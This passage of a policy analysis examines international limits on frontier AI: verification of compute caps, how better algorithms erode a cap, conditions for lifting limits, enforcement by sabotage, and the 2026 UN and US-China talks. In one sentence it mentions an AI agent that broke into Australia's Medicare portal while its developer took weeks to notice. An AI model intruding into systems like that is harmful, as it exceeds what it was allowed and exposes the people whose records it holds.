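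Inspectors could avoid some of this work by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange a lot of data, whereas answering users' questions does not. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving 128 chips fast links to each other and only a slow link to everything else. The group could still run a chatbot but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, though a new training method that exchanged less data would make the limit less effective.

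The use of a finished model is harder to observe than its development. Inspectors would need to know about every copy and read users' requests, which may contain medical or military secrets. If a closed model's weights never leave one secure data centre, inspectors can watch that data centre, but they can't monitor an open-weight model this way.

Capability thresholds would require inspectors to test models and to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could run only code both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-funded state that tried to cheat.

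Research leaves even less physical evidence. The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so officials could plausibly monitor many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI without being noticed.

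| Method | Amount of training | A model's abilities and use | Content of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chips | Sets an upper limit | No | No |
| Monitoring data centres | Yes, if the records are complete | Partly, for closed models | No |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Yes, if inspectors may test the model | Partly |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks |
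| Satellites and other intelligence | Mostly for large sites | Rarely | Rarely |

Only whistle-blowers can reveal every kind of violation, so the draft treaty would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. This may work well for a secret project with hundreds of staff, some of whom fear what they are building, but it would work less well for a small biological weapons team that a government had picked for its loyalty.

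Most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could often do the same job if states let them enter data centres and install cameras. A government that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive checks than one that could wait for better technology.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Even a cap that everyone obeys becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If an ability now needs *m* times the cap, and the computation it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will fit under the cap after *t* years:

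t = ln(m) / ln(g)

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that *g* is about 3. The other two rates in the table are hypothetical.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | An ability that needs 10 times the cap | An ability that needs 100 times the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Regulators could lower the cap to keep up with progress, but they would soon be regulating ordinary computers. If progress continued at a factor of 3 a year, the limit of 16 undeclared chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor people's home computers, so they would also restrict research. If that slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the cap would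 last nearly three times as long. But a long-lasting cap would then depend on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check.

Nobody knows the true rate of progress in training efficiency. Progress is uneven, and one study that Scher and colleagues cite found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Estimates also depend on which ability researchers measure. A method that makes a model better at predicting text may help much less, or much more, with hacking or laboratory work. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and a figure for training efficiency may not capture gains from better data or from using more computation when a finished model answers a question. Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under a treaty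 that forbids the large experiments companies use to test new methods.

### When to lift the limits

An agreement must also specify when its limits end. Finke examined eight sets of comparable agreements, including nuclear arms treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none had a specific test for deciding whether the treaty had achieved its purpose. Instead, they mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave.

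Finke recommends a five-year compute limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

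If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, abilities that need 243 times the cap today would fit under an unadjusted cap after five years (3⁵ = 243). Finke himself also points out the risk that companies expecting the cap to end would stockpile what they needed to start a much larger training run the day after it expired.

For cyber risk, the organisation could base its conditions on software repair. It might relax a limit once the makers of 500 essential programs had, for a year, repaired 90 percent of serious flaws within two weeks, and once hospitals and power companies had installed the repairs or disconnected the equipment they couldn't repair. Inspectors could measure this, but the agreement would need an independent judge of how serious each flaw is. Companies with money at stake would be tempted to call serious flaws minor, and even honest ratings can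 differ widely, as Claude's and the maintainers' did for the Glasswing flaws.

For pandemic preparedness, the conditions could include DNA suppliers catching a high share of secret test orders, laboratories identifying an unfamiliar pathogen within a set number of days, and governments storing enough protective equipment. Exercises can test each of these but can't show that together they would contain an engineered virus, so governments could meet every condition and still be badly prepared. Finke expects this kind of trade-off, since the conditions that are easiest to verify often measure the danger less accurately.

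A period without attacks would be an especially poor condition for lifting a limit based on biological risk. The 2025 survey's estimates of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 0.3 percent and, with more capable AI, 1.5 percent. The chance of five years without such an epidemic would be about 98.5 percent at the lower rate and 93 percent at the higher one, so five quiet years would provide almost no evidence about which rate was right. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep a limit in place could deliberately cause incidents.

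His four-month notice period for withdrawal also suits cyber risk better than biological risk, because four months is enough to fix many software flaws but not to prepare for a new pathogen. Scher and colleagues would instead require a year's notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters. That would protect the other countries better, but a country that had decided to leave would have little reason to comply.

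### Enforcement and countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would settle most disputes through questions and inspections. An accused country would have five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal decision to inspect. That decision would require a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country could also rely on its own intelligence services, which would partly make up for this, but those services can't easily see what a chip inside a military base is computing.

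Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out of the agreement. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members also forbade that. The sales ban would put strong pressure on most countries to join, because advanced chips come from few factories. It would have less effect on a country that had already bought or smuggled enough chips, or could make its own.

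If sanctions failed, the draft would let members sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. This would not require a treaty.

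Such threats work only if states can see what their rivals are doing and agree on what would justify an attack. Otherwise, a government might bomb a data centre that was running a weather model, or miss the dangerous one. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its chips or spread them out, which would make verification harder. The draft treaty would instead gather chips in known places, partly so that other states could disable them. A government that distrusts its rivals may reject the treaty for that reason.

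The draft's appeal to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter is also legally questionable, because the Charter describes that right as applying when an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. Countries that join could agree in advance to accept certain actions, but that consent would not extend to countries that stay out.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous and could start the war that AI limits should help to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons despite sanctions, is a less encouraging precedent.

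Proposals less violent than air strikes include switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Either would make cheating less attractive. But tamper-resistant controls of this kind are probably years away, and each country would have to trust a rival with the power to turn off services that its businesses and hospitals use.

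Sabotage is also poorly suited to preventing cyber and biological misuse, because it needs a large, visible target, such as a data centre training a superintelligence. It would not stop a criminal gang from using a model from the internet, or a small laboratory from training a biological tool on 16 chips. Police, DNA suppliers and software makers are better placed to deal with those cases.

### Which design fits which risk

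Capability thresholds fit biological risk best, provided that they apply to specialised tools as well as general models. States would have to test any model trained on data about dangerous viruses, even if the training run was small. Adding a ban on AI-made biological weapons would take little extra effort and would give police and companies clearer duties. Neither measure would be easy to verify, but few developers train models on such data, so inspectors would have fewer places to look than if they had to supervise all AI.

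For cyber risk, thresholds could trigger tests and a few months of staged access whenever a model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Staged access gives defenders a head start only if the model isn't stolen, and licensing would add protection against theft. A lasting halt is harder to justify, because defenders need better models too. A promise not to attack hospitals and power grids, along with hotlines between governments, would address the danger of escalation more directly than any limit on training.

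The compute cap is better suited to the danger Scher and colleagues designed it for than to cyber and biological risk. Against those risks it would be expensive, and attackers would still have existing models and small specialised ones. It might become worth considering for biology if safeguards on general models kept failing and tests showed that attackers needed those models more than specialised tools. Governments would then also have to accept limits on AI research, or the cap would lose its effect within a few years.

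## Which governments would have to agree

The restrictions differ in how many governments have to agree to them. American and Chinese companies build the strongest models, so for some restrictions those two governments would be nearly enough. A restriction on dangerous biological tools is narrower but would need many more governments to agree, because a university laboratory with a few chips might be able to train such a tool.

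### Whose consent each restriction needs

| Restriction | Governments that must agree | What happens if one stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited access to a closed model | The developer's own government, or none if the company acts by itself | A foreign developer may offer the same ability |
| No publication of dangerous frontier weights | Every country with a developer able to publish a comparable model | One publication gives everyone the ability |
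| Limits on dangerous biological tools | Every country with a laboratory able to build one | A laboratory there can publish the tool |
| Compute cap | The United States and China, helped by countries that control the chip supply | Training continues in the country outside |
| Binding UN duty on all states | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members, including no veto from the five permanent ones | One permanent member's veto is enough to block it |

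The number of governments that would have to agree to a limit on open weights could grow. If the United States and China both banned publishing weights, researchers could move to another country with large data centres and publish from there.

Countries that control the chip supply could together keep new chips from a country that refused to join a cap. Taiwan makes most of the advanced logic chips, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. These countries would find it much harder to restrain the United States, whose companies design most AI chips and already own enormous numbers of them. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military support.

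### What the Security Council heard

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but never specifically the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France thought the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

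Yoshua Bengio called AI a threat that "none can contain alone". He is right about published weights and epidemics, but that doesn't mean every country has to agree to every limit. If the United States and China jointly stopped their companies from building a more dangerous closed model, most other countries wouldn't need to join the agreement until their own developers caught up. Bengio also rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc.

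The four invited speakers asked for a mix of standards, which set out how to measure or manage a danger; cooperation, which means sharing information or help; and restrictions, which forbid something. Xinhua reports that Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share newly found vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue wanted companies to be required to share full records of their agents' actions, and he wanted wider use of open-source AI. Neither proposed an international limit on models. Dario Amodei proposed standards and incident reports as well as a ban on AI-made biological weapons, and only Bengio asked for licences.

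The five permanent members were further from restriction than the speakers.

| Government | Standards | Cooperation | International limits on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Each country builds its own expertise | Sharing good practice | Rejects them |
| China | Stronger regulatory frameworks | Emergency response, open-source AI | Offered none, and attacked technological monopoly |
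| Britain | One set of global principles and standards | Testing, and a place for AI in its 2027 G20 presidency | None among its priorities |
| France | Rules that states make jointly at the UN | A global governance mechanism | Wants development to keep pace with control, but named no limit |
| Russia | Controls that each state sets for itself | Talks between governments, by consensus | Leaves them to each state |

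Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also gives the fullest account of the reply by China's ambassador, Fu Cong. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. But he wanted large technology companies to submit to regulation by law.

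The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that governments couldn't leave safety to private companies. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his priorities were rigorous testing, more openness from companies and better defences. He also wanted a "system of assurance around model development", which could become a licensing system if governments gave someone the power to stop an unsafe model.

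France came closest to asking for a limit. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's abilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. That principle would justify a pause whenever safety research fell behind, but Barrot didn't say who would decide that it had. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026), also describes the Russian position, which would let any government hold up the talks by withholding consensus.

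### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier models, have been talking since the spring. In May, after President Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. According to the GCSP commentary, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that month that they would also establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Such a protocol could have restricted access in a meaningful way, but public accounts of the later summits don't mention one.

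After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China each published their own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the two governments promise a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The commitments are almost the same, except that the White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calls it AI.

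Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The governments can use the line to report only incidents they know about. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and its developer again took weeks to notice and weeks more to tell anyone, the White House would have nothing to report for months. The line would work much better if both countries also required their companies to report intrusions quickly.

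Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Shared testing methods could still be useful later, because two governments that want to limit dangerous models first have to agree on how to recognise one. But they may be reluctant to share the most useful tests, because a good test of whether a model can hack into a power station reveals something about how to do it.

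Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But no written statement recorded this understanding, VOA reports. According to Xinhua's account, cited by Rediff (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz).

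If Bessent's account is accurate, this is a restriction on use, and it is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It addresses the danger that automated systems will escalate a crisis before people have time to think. But the two governments haven't said which actions are "major", so an automated cyberattack on a power grid might not count. They also haven't said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Even approving every strike may add little protection if an officer has ten seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

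The United States has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced an agreement to limit building or releasing models that the two could sign there.

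### What each side would lose

The American government treats its lead in AI as something to protect. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to Arab News, Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also said he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

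A freeze would keep the leading country ahead, but that appeals to it mainly if it expects its rival to catch up, and Trump says he doesn't expect China to. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, say Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Some of this is surely bravado, but if each government believes time is on its side, each will think it would lose by stopping now.

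China has further reasons to object to slowing down. A cap would make it harder for China to close the gap, and after years of American chip controls, its officials may see a cap as another such control. Limits on open weights would be worse for China, because its companies publish many of the best open models and its government uses AI to win partners. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. A ban on publishing frontier weights can't work unless China agrees to it, and China would probably give up more than anyone else by agreeing.

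European governments depend on foreign models, so they have more to gain from seeing how those models are built and tested than from a contest over who builds the most. They also have little power to make the developers stop. Britain's AI Security Institute works closely with the American government and American companies, so Britain may be especially reluctant to push for limits that Washington opposes.

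Developing countries worry about being excluded from AI. The technology came up in 128 of the 194 statements in September's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier, and equal access was one of the main themes. Renata Dwan, a UN Foundation fellow who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted language on AI safety during those negotiations. They suspected such language was a way to deny them the technology, as they felt the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had done. She sees more agreement on safety now.

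Other countries can reasonably be suspicious of a proposal that would let today's leaders keep their models and stop everyone else from building similar ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement would probably need a comparable offer, such as defensive models or help running them, and the countries able to make that offer are now competing for customers.

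### Agreement on dangers without agreement on limits

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argues that the major powers are nonetheless converging. According to the GCSP commentary, the group's July 2026 report, *The Essential Convergence*, places cyber escalation and biological uplift among four extreme risks that governments in very different political systems recognise. Almost no government disputes that AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen.

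National rules also appear to be converging. Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, while China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York's law sets a reporting window of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports. These rules would make an international reporting standard easier to write, since governments could start from duties they already impose at home.

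The instruments on the report's list are a compute threshold, tests before release and incident reports. These identify a dangerous model or alert others to an accident, but none of them forbids anything. If American and Chinese officials ran the same test on the same model and agreed that it could help an undergraduate make a weapon, the list wouldn't specify whether the developer must add safeguards, withhold the weights or stop training. Sundeep Waslekar, the report's main author, wants to avoid centralised global regulation. That makes the proposal easier to accept, partly because it leaves the hardest question, what to do about a dangerous model, to each government.

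Governments that agree on the danger are more likely to agree on limits in biology, where they have already renounced the weapons, than in cyberspace. A government can fear an attack on its nuclear command systems and still want to keep the ability to attack other networks.

### What smaller coalitions could do

A group of governments could act without the United States or China. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia, for example, could make independent tests and prompt incident reports a condition of selling frontier models in their markets. Their leverage would depend on how much those markets are worth to developers compared with the cost of complying.

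Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, $25 billion of it in the coalition's countries. If the tests and reports cost $2 billion, the developer will comply. If the coalition instead tells it to cancel its next model, which would lose it $40 billion in sales, the developer loses less by leaving those markets and building the model anyway. The coalition's defenders would then lack access to a model they need, and attackers elsewhere could still misuse it. A market rule can therefore make a model safer or better understood, but it is unlikely to stop an American company from building one.

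Europe's record is consistent with this. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* notes that the EU's AI Act already bans some practices, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But these bans cover how people use AI, and none limits what a system may be able to do. The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which is the kind of condition a large market can enforce.

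Coalitions could achieve more against specialised biological tools. Suppose ten laboratories in the world could build and publish a dangerous one, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40 percent a year. If a coalition contains eight of the ten and stops them all, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Even so, the coalition would delay publication more than prevent it, because the chance that at least one of the two outside laboratories publishes within ten years is still about 64 percent.

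The coalition could use the extra years to expand DNA screening and disease surveillance, neither of which needs American or Chinese permission. Restricting general frontier models would gain it much less time, because the developers most likely to publish the weights of dangerous models would be outside the coalition.

### Which restrictions have support

The measures with the clearest support would not restrict frontier AI. Both leading governments have endorsed an incident line in writing. Bessent expects them to share testing methods, and Britain wants common global standards. The closest the two presidents have come to discussing a limit is human control of major military actions, and the only evidence for that discussion is one American official's account.

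A ban on using AI to make biological weapons should be the easiest restriction to agree on, but the permanent members did not take up Amodei's proposal in their reported speeches. The United States backed Bessent's proposed protocol against terrorists' use of advanced models in May, but there is no public sign that the two governments have written it.

No permanent member of the UN Security Council has publicly backed an international licence for frontier models, and the American government objects to mandatory licensing even at home. None is visibly sponsoring a joint ban on publishing frontier weights either, and China is promoting open models abroad. Some researchers and legislators support a compute cap or a general pause. Either measure would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither government has offered to negotiate one.
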